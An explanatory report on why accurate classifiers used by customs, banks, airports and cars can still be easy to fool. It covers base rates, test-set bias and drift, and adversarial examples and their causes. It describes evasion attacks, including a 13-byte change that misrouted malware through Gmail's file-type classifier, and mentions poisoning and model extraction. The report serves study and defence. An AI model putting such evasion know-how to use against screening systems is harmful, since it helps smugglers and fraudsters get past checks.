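# Accuracy and Security in Automated Classifiers Used for High-Stakes Decisions

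## What does a classifier's accuracy measure, and what does it leave out?

A classifier is a program that assigns a case, such as an image, a bank transaction or a customs declaration, to one of several categories, often just two, such as fraudulent and genuine. Customs services use classifiers to choose which containers to open, banks use them to choose which payments to stop, and transport operators use them to compare travellers' faces with passport photographs or to read road signs. The people who build and buy classifiers mostly judge them by accuracy, the share of test cases labelled correctly. Accuracy describes performance on a fixed set of past cases. It is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform once a smuggler or fraudster is trying to get a particular case through, and it can mislead even when nobody is trying to evade the classifier.

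### From input to decision

Most classifiers learn from examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs fit past cases with known labels. In deployment, the classifier handles new cases whose labels nobody knows yet.

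The software turns each new case into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, or the declared value, weight, origin and tariff code in a customs declaration. The classifier combines those numbers into a score, say between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the case resembles the illicit ones in the training data. The software flags the case if the score is above a threshold and clears it otherwise.

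The organisation chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more illicit cases but also stops more legitimate ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this in a footnote with a rule that classifies anything with a large red nose as a clown. The rule finds every clown, but it also misclassifies Rudolph the reindeer as one.

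A false positive is a legitimate case that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an illicit case that it clears. Accuracy counts each as one error, regardless of its consequences. Other measures separate the two. The detection rate (often called recall, or the true positive rate) is the share of illicit cases that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are illicit. An officer who has to open the flagged containers will mostly notice precision, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are illicit. The base rate is not a property of the classifier.

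### A million declarations

Suppose a customs service receives 1,000,000 declarations, of which 0.5% are illicit, and runs a classifier that correctly labels 95% of both the illicit and the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| All | 54,500 | 945,500 | 1,000,000 |

Accuracy and the detection rate are both 95%. Precision is 4,750 out of 54,500, or about 8.7%, so officers would open between eleven and twelve flagged consignments for each illicit one they found. A classifier that cleared every declaration would have a higher accuracy, 99.5%, because it would be right about all 995,000 legitimate declarations, but it would catch no illicit consignments.

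With *p* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

precision = *p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*a*)

When *p* is small, the false-alarm term dominates. In the example, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% increases precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% increases it to about 49%.

Axelsson did the same calculation for software that detects intrusions on a computer network, assuming a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions. Even if the detector misses nothing, its false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. He expected the person on duty to learn quite quickly to ignore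 the alarms.

Test sets can hide the problem, because developers often give them a far higher share of illicit cases than real traffic has. On a test set that is half illicit, the classifier in the table would show a precision of 95%. Even specialists make this kind of mistake fairly often. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used performance measures at least partly unsuited to the task.

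### The assumption behind every test score

Reporting the detection rate and the precision at a realistic base rate would repair much of this. It would leave alone an assumption on which all of these measures rest: that future cases come from the same distribution as the test set. A distribution here means which kinds of case turn up, with which labels, and how often. Write *D* for it, *x* for a case, *y* for its correct label and *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer. Then:

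accuracy = Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* ], for a case (*x*, *y*) drawn at random from *D*

A test estimates this probability by counting. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the error rate on a test set the best unbiased estimate of the error rate on the distribution that supplied the test set. The estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased for any other distribution. Even on the right distribution, a test can estimate accuracy precisely and the detection rate much less precisely. A random sample of 10,000 declarations estimates an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.4 percentage points, but at a base rate of 0.5% it contains only about 50 illicit declarations, so the detection rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

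Arp and colleagues show how a test set that does not represent real-world data can make a classifier look better than it is. They combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. On this mixture, a known malware detector reached an accuracy of 99.4% and a detection rate of 96.4%. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google's store. Accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the detection rate fell to 84.6%, so the share of malware the detector missed more than quadrupled. The detector had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from, and one of the five features that counted most towards a "harmless" verdict was the web address of Google's store.

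Conditions can also stop matching those of the test after a classifier goes into service. One cause is accidental corruption of the inputs, such as by fog, a dirty lens or a bad scan. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measures the effect on image classifiers with a score averaged over 75 corruptions (each type at five levels of severity). Another cause is drift, a change over time in how the inputs relate to the correct label. For example, traders may switch goods and routes, so that an old warning sign is no longer useful for prediction. A test set that mixes past and future cases conceals drift, because the classifier has in effect been trained on future cases.

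The third cause is an opponent who chooses the inputs. Unlike corruption or drift, an opponent searches for the classifier's weaknesses, so one that ordinary traffic exposes once in a million cases can become the only one that matters. Gilmer and colleagues describe the crudest version, the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered cases until one gets through. Against a detection rate of 95%, an attacker who makes fourteen independent attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attempts may have serious consequences for a smuggler but none for someone probing an online form. Once one kind of consignment has got through, the smuggler can send more like it, and the detection rate for that traffic may be close to zero while the official figure is still 95%.

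Gilmer and colleagues accept that when an attacker moves first and follows a fixed procedure, the attacker's inputs form a distribution, so the defender can collect some and retrain the classifier on them. This fails when the attacker designs each input for the current classifier, because retraining then changes the inputs too, leaving no stable distribution to sample.

"Robustness" means how well a classifier keeps its performance when its inputs change. The word covers all three causes, so it is hard to interpret on its own. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the EU's AI Act, compares two medical image classifiers. The developers of the first, which reads kidney cancer tissue, tested robustness with six kinds of deliberate attack. For the second, which reads chest X-rays, robustness meant performance on patients from a different population. A good result on one of these tests would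 be very little evidence of a good result on the other.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Vassilev and colleagues sort deliberate attacks partly by when they happen and what the attacker wants. In evasion, the attacker changes an input during use so that the classifier mislabels it. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the classifier learns the wrong thing. In model extraction, the attacker learns details of the classifier's design or parameters, often by sending it queries. Evasion is the main concern here because smugglers, fraudsters and impostors control what they submit but seldom how the classifier was trained.

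The product of evasion is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong. To make this exact, let *S*(*x*) be the set of all versions of the case *x* that the attacker is able and willing to submit, including *x* itself, and such that the correct label stays the same. For an illicit consignment, *S*(*x*) might hold every rewriting of the declaration under which the same goods still arrive. An adversarial example for *x* is then any *x*′ in *S*(*x*) with *f*(*x*′) ≠ *y*, and:

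robust accuracy = Pr[ *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*) ], for a case (*x*, *y*) drawn at random from *D*

Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which *S*(*x*) contains only *x*. Enlarging *S*(*x*) can lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set up training in the same way. For each case, they take the allowed change that does the most damage, then average that damage over all cases.

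Vassilev and colleagues describe accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. The two can differ greatly. Suppose every case has 20 allowed versions and the classifier gets exactly 19 of them right. It is right 95% of the time if the version is picked at random, but never if an opponent who knows which version fails picks it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that robust accuracy involves both a worst case and an average, since it takes the worst version of each case and then averages over the cases. A robust accuracy of 90% therefore means that the classifier gets at least one allowed version wrong in 10% of cases.

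The figure also means little without a description of *S*(*x*). Researchers mostly work with images and let the attacker change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, partly because that rule is easy to specify. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits that stayed more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks of this kind that they tried. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background of such images, by as much as they liked, and left the digit legible, the same classifier got none of them right. They also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make invisible changes, and found no convincing example. A smuggler's altered customs declaration, for instance, doesn't need to resemble an earlier version, because customs officers never saw that version.

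*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Attacks are usually divided by the attacker's knowledge into white-box attacks, which use the classifier's internals, and black-box attacks, which do not.

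Even when *S*(*x*) is settled, testers can't try every member of it on a realistic classifier, so they run a number of attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), for instance, counts a malicious file as evading detection if at least one attack tried on it succeeds. The accuracy measured this way is an upper limit, because an untried attack might do better. The true accuracy can be much lower. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 published defences to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

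Robust accuracy also has the base-rate problem. The program that clears every declaration has a robust accuracy of 99.5%, since no rewriting of a legitimate declaration will make it raise a flag. A customs service would want to know the robust detection rate, which is the share of illicit cases that the classifier still flags under every allowed alteration. The malware paper reports its results in that form.

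### Robustness of a model, security of a system

Robustness is a property of the model, whereas security depends on whether the whole system, including people and procedures, still does its job when someone tries to defeat it. A system can therefore be secure with a model that isn't robust, or insecure with one that is. Gilmer and colleagues discuss an altered cheque that makes a bank's classifier read too large an amount. A teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the payment, so the fraudster gains little. They also discuss a stop sign that someone has knocked over. Robustness to stickers on the sign doesn't help a car whose designers never planned for a missing sign.

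Some methods can certify that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such a certificate does not show whether the answer was correct to begin with, or whether an attacker had already altered the input. A classifier that always gives the same answer can be certified for every input, even when that answer is wrong. Their worry that the word "guaranteed" will persuade organisations to drop their other precautions seems reasonable.

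In Gmail, a more accurate component introduced a security vulnerability. Gmail checks attachments for malware in stages, one of which uses a classifier named Magika to identify each file's type and send it to a scanner for that type. Google adopted Magika because it had higher precision and recall than older tools on many file types, and reported that 11% more files reached specialised scanners for malicious documents as a result. Magika's developers had never presented it as resistant to attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made Magika misjudge its type in 90% of cases. The file then went to the wrong scanner, and the researchers confirmed with Google's engineers that malware could pass through the whole pipeline this way. The attacker did not have to fool the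 specialised malware scanner, which would have been harder. Google has since deployed a hardened version, against which a well-resourced attacker must change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues do not describe the problem as solved. They aimed to make the attack harder until the file-type classifier was no longer the easiest part of the system to attack.

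## Which decisions do customs, banks and transport leave to classifiers?

The harm a fooled classifier can do depends on how its answer is used. Gmail acted automatically on its file-type classifier's answers, whereas a customs officer who sees the same X-ray image as the classifier can disagree with it. Uses in customs, banking and transport fall into four degrees of delegation, which differ in what happens when no person intervenes.

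| Degree | What the classifier does | If nobody steps in | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks | Puts cases in order for people to examine | The case goes through unexamined | Freight X-rays in Lithuania; the planned US "Detective Border"; money-laundering alerts |
| Recommends | Proposes an action that a person has to take | The case waits | Marked items on cabin-baggage scans in Frankfurt; possible sanctions matches |
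| Acts unless overruled | Carries out a decision that a person can reverse | The decision stands | Declined card payments; cruise control that follows road signs |
| Acts alone | Decides when no person could step in, or none is looking | The decision stands | Approved card payments; bags that raise no alarm under "alarm-only viewing"; driverless taxis |

One system can belong in two rows, because organisations often treat the cases it flags differently from the cases it clears. A bank may have staff review the payments its software stops but none of those it lets through. The bank can then truthfully say that a person decides about every suspicious payment. But fraudsters and smugglers are trying to be cleared, and if they succeed, a person may never review their case.

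### Customs

Lithuania's customs service uses a system named DIRVA to analyse X-ray images of trucks and railway wagons, of which there are around 1,000 a day when all border posts are open. The WTO's *Smarter Screening*, a case study from the World Trade Organization, describes what DIRVA does after each scan:

1. It checks the quality of the image and, if the image is unusable, gives the reason for a new scan.
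2. It identifies the type of wagon or road vehicle and selects the algorithm best suited to that type.
3. It reads the vehicle's number from the image, comparing both sides of a wagon where it can.
4. It matches the number with the customs declaration, using the scanning date as a further check.
5. It looks for anomalies in the X-ray image, gives a risk score as a percentage, and draws a box around any item that may be undeclared.
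6. It ranks the vehicles by risk.

Analysts at headquarters then decide which vehicles need a new scan and which officers should open. DIRVA makes no binding decisions, so it belongs under "ranks", though it also makes some recommendations. The ranking still matters a lot, because analysts have up to 30 minutes for a train of around 60 wagons. If they run out of time, the wagons at the bottom of the list go through based on their scores.

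Two features of the design affect how much the scores can be trusted. First, the type check in step 2 decides which algorithm analyses the image, so an error there can make the later analysis wrong. Second, officers feed the results of physical inspections back into DIRVA, and the service uses them to evaluate and retrain it. This is sensible, but if officers open mainly the high-ranked wagons, the feedback will contain few of the cases that DIRVA wrongly ranked low.

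DIRVA took about two years to build and introduce, and cost about EUR 2.2 million including tax, warranty and maintenance. According to Lithuanian Customs' *2025 Annual Report*, the service X-rayed 76,846 rail freight cars and 101,728 road vehicles that year, or about 490 a day. That is roughly half the WTO's figure, as might be expected since Lithuania has closed several of its road crossings. The service also uses other tools, and criminal intelligence led to 81% of the cigarette smuggling cases it detected. Separately, it introduced a machine-learning model that assesses whether declared customs values are reliable and estimates how much extra duty might be due.

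In mid-2024, the World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body with 186 members, asked its members about technology and received 116 replies (WCO, 2024). Twelve members had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing or piloting it, and 45 were considering it. These numbers are probably higher now. They cover AI of any kind, so a chatbot that answers traders' questions might count as much as a system that selects containers for inspection.

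The survey led to a guide for customs services, the WCO's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Customs* (2025). China Customs funded the guide, which, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily reflect the WCO's views and did not go through the WCO's formal approval process. It presents neural networks as a way to find signs of smuggling or false declarations in past shipment data, and a variant that works on networks of relationships as a way to find suspicious links between traders. The executive summary recommends pilot projects, cost-benefit analysis and regular audits for bias and inaccuracy. The guide's security advice covers encryption, access control and data-protection law, which protect the data that customs holds but don't stop a trader from wording a declaration so that the classifier clears it.

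The most ambitious plan is the AI-enabled "Detective Border", which the White House outlined in August 2026 in *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a report on goods that exporters route through third countries to escape tariffs. Software would compare each shipment's declared origin, route and components with expected patterns, and check whether the supposed place of production has the capacity to make the goods. It would rank shipments on a very large scale and direct officers to the most likely offenders. US Customs and Border Protection already uses AI to target shipments and inspect containers. The combined platform is still under development, although parts of the report describe it in the present tense.

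It will be hard to tell how well the Detective Border works. The White House collected five estimates of the yearly value of illegal transshipment or related trade, ranging from about $40 billion to $303 billion. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions, but the base rate is still very uncertain, so nobody can predict the precision of the alerts. The correct label can also be uncertain, because rules on where a product originates rest on case law that the White House calls complex and prone to inconsistent application. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) adds that nobody knows how much of the recent shift in supply chains is illicit and how much reflects legitimate changes in production.

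### Banks

Banks generally leave more decisions to classifiers than customs services do, because they have to make many of them within seconds. When a customer pays by card, a classifier typically scores the payment for fraud using details such as the amount, the merchant and the customer's past spending. The bank approves a low-scoring payment at once, and declines a high-scoring one or asks the customer to confirm it. The classifier approves payments alone, but the bank can overrule a decline if the customer contacts it.

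Banks leave more to people when they screen payments against sanctions lists. Software compares the names of the payer and the recipient with the lists and holds any payment with a close match until an analyst releases or rejects it. Checks for money laundering mostly happen after the payment, when software searches accounts for suspicious patterns, such as many small deposits followed by a large transfer abroad, and raises alerts. Investigators decide which alerts to report to the authorities, but they rarely see accounts that the software didn't flag.

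In credit scoring, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. A lender may automatically approve applications above one cut-off, refuse those below another, and send the rest to an employee. Remote identity checks often work similarly. A new customer photographs an identity document and their own face, and software checks whether the document looks genuine, whether the faces match and whether a live person is in front of the camera. Doubtful cases go to a reviewer. If the result is a clear pass, the company may open the account without an employee seeing the pictures.

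*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the most useful baseline for how common these uses are. The Bank of England ran the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK financial regulator. Of the 118 firms that replied, 75% used AI. A third used it to detect fraud, and another 31% expected to do so within three years. Firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI. They described 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software can make a range of decisions itself but people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

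The survey's 2% figure is a share of uses, so it does not show what share of decisions software takes. A fraud classifier that scores millions of payments counts once, as does a tool that summarises contracts for the legal department. Semi-autonomous systems also decide many cases alone. One that refers 1% of payments to staff decides the other 99% itself. Outside suppliers provided 64% of the uses in risk and compliance, and 46% of all firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

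These figures are two years old. The Bank and the FCA kept a new survey open until 31 July 2026, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expected the results by the end of the year. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, described AI as moving rapidly from experiments at the edge of finance to its core. Finastra, which sells software to banks, found that all but 1% of UK financial firms use AI, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'*. Finastra has an interest in that result, but it is plausible. It is still a poor guide to how many decisions firms delegate to AI, because a firm can use AI widely without letting it decide anything.

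### Roads and airports

Many cars use a camera and a classifier to read road signs. In 2023, 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered this. Often the car only displays the speed limit, which amounts to a recommendation. Some cars also adjust the cruise control to the new limit unless the driver overrules them. Driver-assistance systems that steer and brake likewise act unless overruled, and the driver is supposed to keep watching. A driverless taxi has no driver to overrule it. Remote staff may be able to help a car that is stuck, but they can't step in during the second or so it has to recognise a stop sign.

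Airports are changing faster, though in both examples here the software only makes recommendations to staff. Fraport, which operates Frankfurt Airport, announced on 22 January 2026 (Bielby, 2026) that it had begun regular use of software that finds prohibited items in cabin baggage. According to Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, the software runs on more than 50 CT scanners, which produce three-dimensional X-ray images, across all the airport's terminals. It helps security staff evaluate the images, and the staff make the final decision. In the United States, SeeTrue (2026) reported in July that its detection software was running on several lanes for pre-vetted travellers at airports serving World Cup host cities. That software presents its results to the scanner's operator.

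The next step is "alarm-only viewing", in which staff look only at the images that the software has flagged. In April 2026 Smiths Detection (2026), the manufacturer of the Frankfurt scanners, announced a European certification that allows this for cabin baggage on one of its models. a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* quotes an industry representative as saying that bags without an alarm pass through "without manual inspection", which means the classifier alone clears them. The certification permits alarm-only viewing but does not show how many airports have adopted it.

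Passenger Terminal Today notes that airports have used alarm-only viewing to screen hold baggage for years. But the hold-baggage algorithms look for explosives, while a cabin-baggage system also has to recognise scissors, axes, ammunition and blunt objects. Good performance on hold baggage therefore probably does not guarantee good performance on cabin baggage.

### Why delegation grows

The most obvious reason customs services use classifiers is volume. More than 11 million containers reach the United States by sea each year, 11 million by truck and 2.7 million by rail, according to Tufts Now (2025). In Lithuania, the number of customs documents rose by 31% in 2025, to more than 8.43 million, mainly because of low-value and postal consignments. The customs service had 1,893 staff and 370 vacancies at the end of that year.

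Time limits add to the pressure to automate. Lithuanian Customs aimed to process 78% of standard import declarations within an hour in 2025 and managed about 74%. A customs service that misses such a target has a reason to examine fewer consignments or automate more of the work. Human review before each decision was never practical for card payments or moving cars.

Staff costs also favour the higher degrees of delegation. The Lufthansa Group (2023), lobbying for faster certification, argued that automatic detection would let fewer employees check more passengers and bags. In *Automated X-ray image interpretation*, a presentation on customs inspections, Slegt describes the aim as "do more per time unit". Software that marks suspicious items on images may help staff to find more, but it saves little labour if they still study every image. It saves much more when they stop looking at unmarked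 images. An organisation that buys a system to aid its staff will therefore be tempted to let it clear cases alone later, and should probably test it for that role from the start.

### What organisations offer as evidence

For airport scanners, the main evidence is certification. Smiths Detection and SeeTrue both cite official performance standards, and Fraport cites several months of joint testing with the German Federal Police. None of the three announcements gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, or results for bags packed to defeat the software. Such results may exist, but regulators have a good reason to keep detection rates secret, since a published weakness would help attackers. This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the claims. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that many suppliers make great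 claims and that independent verification has been difficult. It also warns that certification has to keep up with traffickers, who increasingly ship guns as small parts, sometimes split between bags, or make them from materials that look different in an X-ray.

Accuracy figures are more common in publicity about research. Tufts Now reported that a new method for finding contraband in cargo X-rays is accurate 98% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to how the method would perform at a port. If it raised a false alarm on 2% of the roughly 25 million containers that enter the United States each year, officers would face about half a million needless alarms, or some 1,350 a day. Some accounts give no figure. An article in WCO News says an Indian system for analysing X-ray images identifies suspicious items "with accuracy".

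Government reports tend to count activity. The White House reports that the number of shipments in which US customs found discrepancies after release rose from 93,744 to 323,677 between two 526-day periods. More cheating, more checking or better targeting could each explain the rise, and the count leaves out whatever customs missed. Lithuanian Customs met its own targets for the number of new data-analysis methods it introduced, but none of its published indicators measures how much contraband DIRVA finds.

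Eight companies bid for the DIRVA contract, according to the award notice in the EU's online journal of public contracts (TED, *Lithuania-Vilnius*, 2023). The customs service chose between them on the experience of their experts (60%) and price (40%). Neither accuracy nor resistance to evasion earned points, so no bidder could win by promising a system that was harder to fool. The system did not exist yet, so there was nothing to measure, and a buyer can instead put minimum requirements in the technical specification.

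Robustness comes up occasionally. Slegt's presentation lists a "just, secure and robust" deployment among the conditions to meet before customs officers rely on the models. In the Bank of England's survey, 88% of firms using AI monitored accuracy, precision, recall or similar measures, and 72% monitored "model robustness and stability". The survey grouped robustness with stability and did not ask specifically about deliberate attacks, so a bank could truthfully report this monitoring if it only checked whether its fraud scores stayed steady from month to month.

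## Why can an accurate classifier be easy to fool, and can training fix it?

A classifier can be right about almost every test case, and keep steady scores from month to month, yet get most of the same cases wrong after someone alters them very slightly. Researchers have known this about image classifiers for more than a decade. Training can make a classifier harder to fool, but so far it has usually reduced accuracy, and it helps mainly against the kinds of change it covered.

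### Many small changes add up

The simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose an opponent wants to lower the score and can change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to reduce every input that has a positive weight by ε, and to increase every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then lowers the score by ε times the size of the weight, and none of them cancel out:

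drop in score = ε · (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A grey image of 100 × 100 pixels gives a classifier 10,000 inputs. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, an opponent who changes each pixel by 1% of the brightness range (ε = 0.01) can lower the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. A person would probably not notice the difference.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by

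ε · √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.01

Noise typically shifts the score a hundred times less than an opponent can. If an image scores 0.5 above the threshold, the opponent needs only half of the permitted change to get it cleared, whereas noise would have to shift the score by 50 times its typical amount. A tester could try a million noisy copies of the image without seeing one error, and might conclude that the classifier was stable.

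If all the weights are the same size, the opponent's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of inputs. That is about 4.5 for a form with 20 fields, much less than for an image. This gives a customs service only limited protection, since a smuggler can often change a field by far more than 1%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published this derivation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were easy to see, but people could still read the digits easily.

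Neural networks, which are not linear, are also easier to fool with chosen changes than with random noise. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network for each of the 45 possible pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then looked for a small change to each photograph that would fool the network. Where they found one, they also tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes, up to ten times as large as the chosen change. The random changes mostly failed to fool the network, even when they made the photograph hard for a person to recognise.

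Sutton and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be nearly perfect and stable under random noise, yet be fooled on almost every case by a small, well-chosen change. In their simplest example, each of two classes evenly fills a ball of radius 1. When the balls have 10,000 dimensions and their centres are 0.1 apart, their formulas give an accuracy above 99.999%. A well-chosen change of length 0.1 fools the classifier on more than 99.999% of cases, while a random change of up to that length fools it on fewer than one in 30,000.

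### Why classifiers rely on fragile signals

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Engineers build them largely from linear or nearly linear parts, which make training easier, so near any one image the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum. The main evidence is that a single-step attack that treats the network as linear works very often. It should have failed more often if the scores curved sharply. The attack made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits and another mislabel 87% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging the answers of twelve networks barely helped, because an attack on all of them together still succeeded 91% of the time.

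This explains how small changes accumulate, but not why training gives weight to thousands of faint signals in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the signals are useful. They call any number computed from the input a feature, *f*(*x*), and scale it to average zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1:

- a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the correct label;
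- it is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an opponent has made the worst allowed change to every input.

A fragile feature helps a classifier predict correctly, but it becomes unreliable when an attacker alters the input. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it gives no preference to a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. The web address that the Android malware detector relied on was similarly fragile, because a malware author could easily copy it.

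Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with an unusual training set:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, picked a class at random, say cat, and altered the photograph slightly so that the classifier would answer "cat".
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although to a person it still showed a dog.
4. They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone.
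5. They tested the new classifier on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the false labels followed a fixed rule, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The alterations must have carried real information about what cats look like in photographs, even though people can't see it. In a second experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on those photographs produced a fairly robust classifier.

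I'd be wrong to stretch this to every adversarial example.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that vulnerability can have other causes, and cited attacks by Preetum Nakkiran that use no predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one trained network. Some fragile features also have meaning for people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argued that many of them are small patterns closely connected to the larger shapes that people recognise.

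### The geometry of many dimensions

Another explanation is that images occupy a space with thousands of dimensions, where nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, a cube with sides of length 0.999 fills only about 0.005% of a cube with sides of length 1. Almost every point in a class could therefore be near the edge of that class, where a small change would move it into another class.

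*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews several theorems that extend this to all classifiers. Under the best-known one, if each class is spread widely enough over the space of possible images, then as the number of pixels grows, almost every image is either already misclassified or would be after a tiny change per pixel, however the classifier is trained.

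But real photographs don't meet the condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the space each class occupies in three sets of images, and found that the share shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With these estimates, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of a successful attack is above some negative number, which is true of any probability. When they attacked networks trained on the same pictures at four resolutions, they still found that the change needed per pixel generally fell as resolution rose. For one undefended classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. It is not yet known whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

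*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy but no robust accuracy, that set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, photographs of one class vary in only about 10. Most inputs in the network's set look like noise to a person, and because the set extends in so many directions, every other image is close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250.

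The gap between the networks and people is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. People also recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph, so the set of images they accept is larger than the set of real photographs. The researchers also started their search from random noise, which may favour noisy-looking samples. The trend across the 18 networks doesn't depend on this comparison, but it is only a correlation.

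Networks appear to store more concepts than they have separate dimensions for, which is called superposition, so a change aimed at one concept also disturbs others. This may help explain why they are easy to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) showed in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found in toy models that more superposition meant less robustness, and that making a model more robust reduced superposition. In a realistic network, its experiments could test only the effect of robustness on superposition.

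These explanations mostly cover different parts of the problem, so they can all be partly right. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, fragile features explain why training gives weight to signals that tiny changes can reverse, and geometry explains why an attacker has so many directions to choose from. The relabelling experiment is the most convincing evidence because it directly tested the effect of changing the training data.

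### Why an attack on one classifier works on another

An adversarial example built against one classifier often fools others, including ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. It is what one would expect if networks learn similar things from similar data, rather than each having its own random quirks.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that neural networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. They tested a linear classifier on attacks that had fooled a deep network. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a much less linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 54.3% of the time.

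Fragile features offer a more specific account of why attacks transfer between networks. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on their falsely labelled photographs, which they had altered to fool a network named ResNet-50. Attacks on ResNet-50 most often fooled the types that had learned most from these photographs. Nakkiran's attacks, which use no predictive feature, don't transfer. According to the 2025 work on interference, models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps between concepts.

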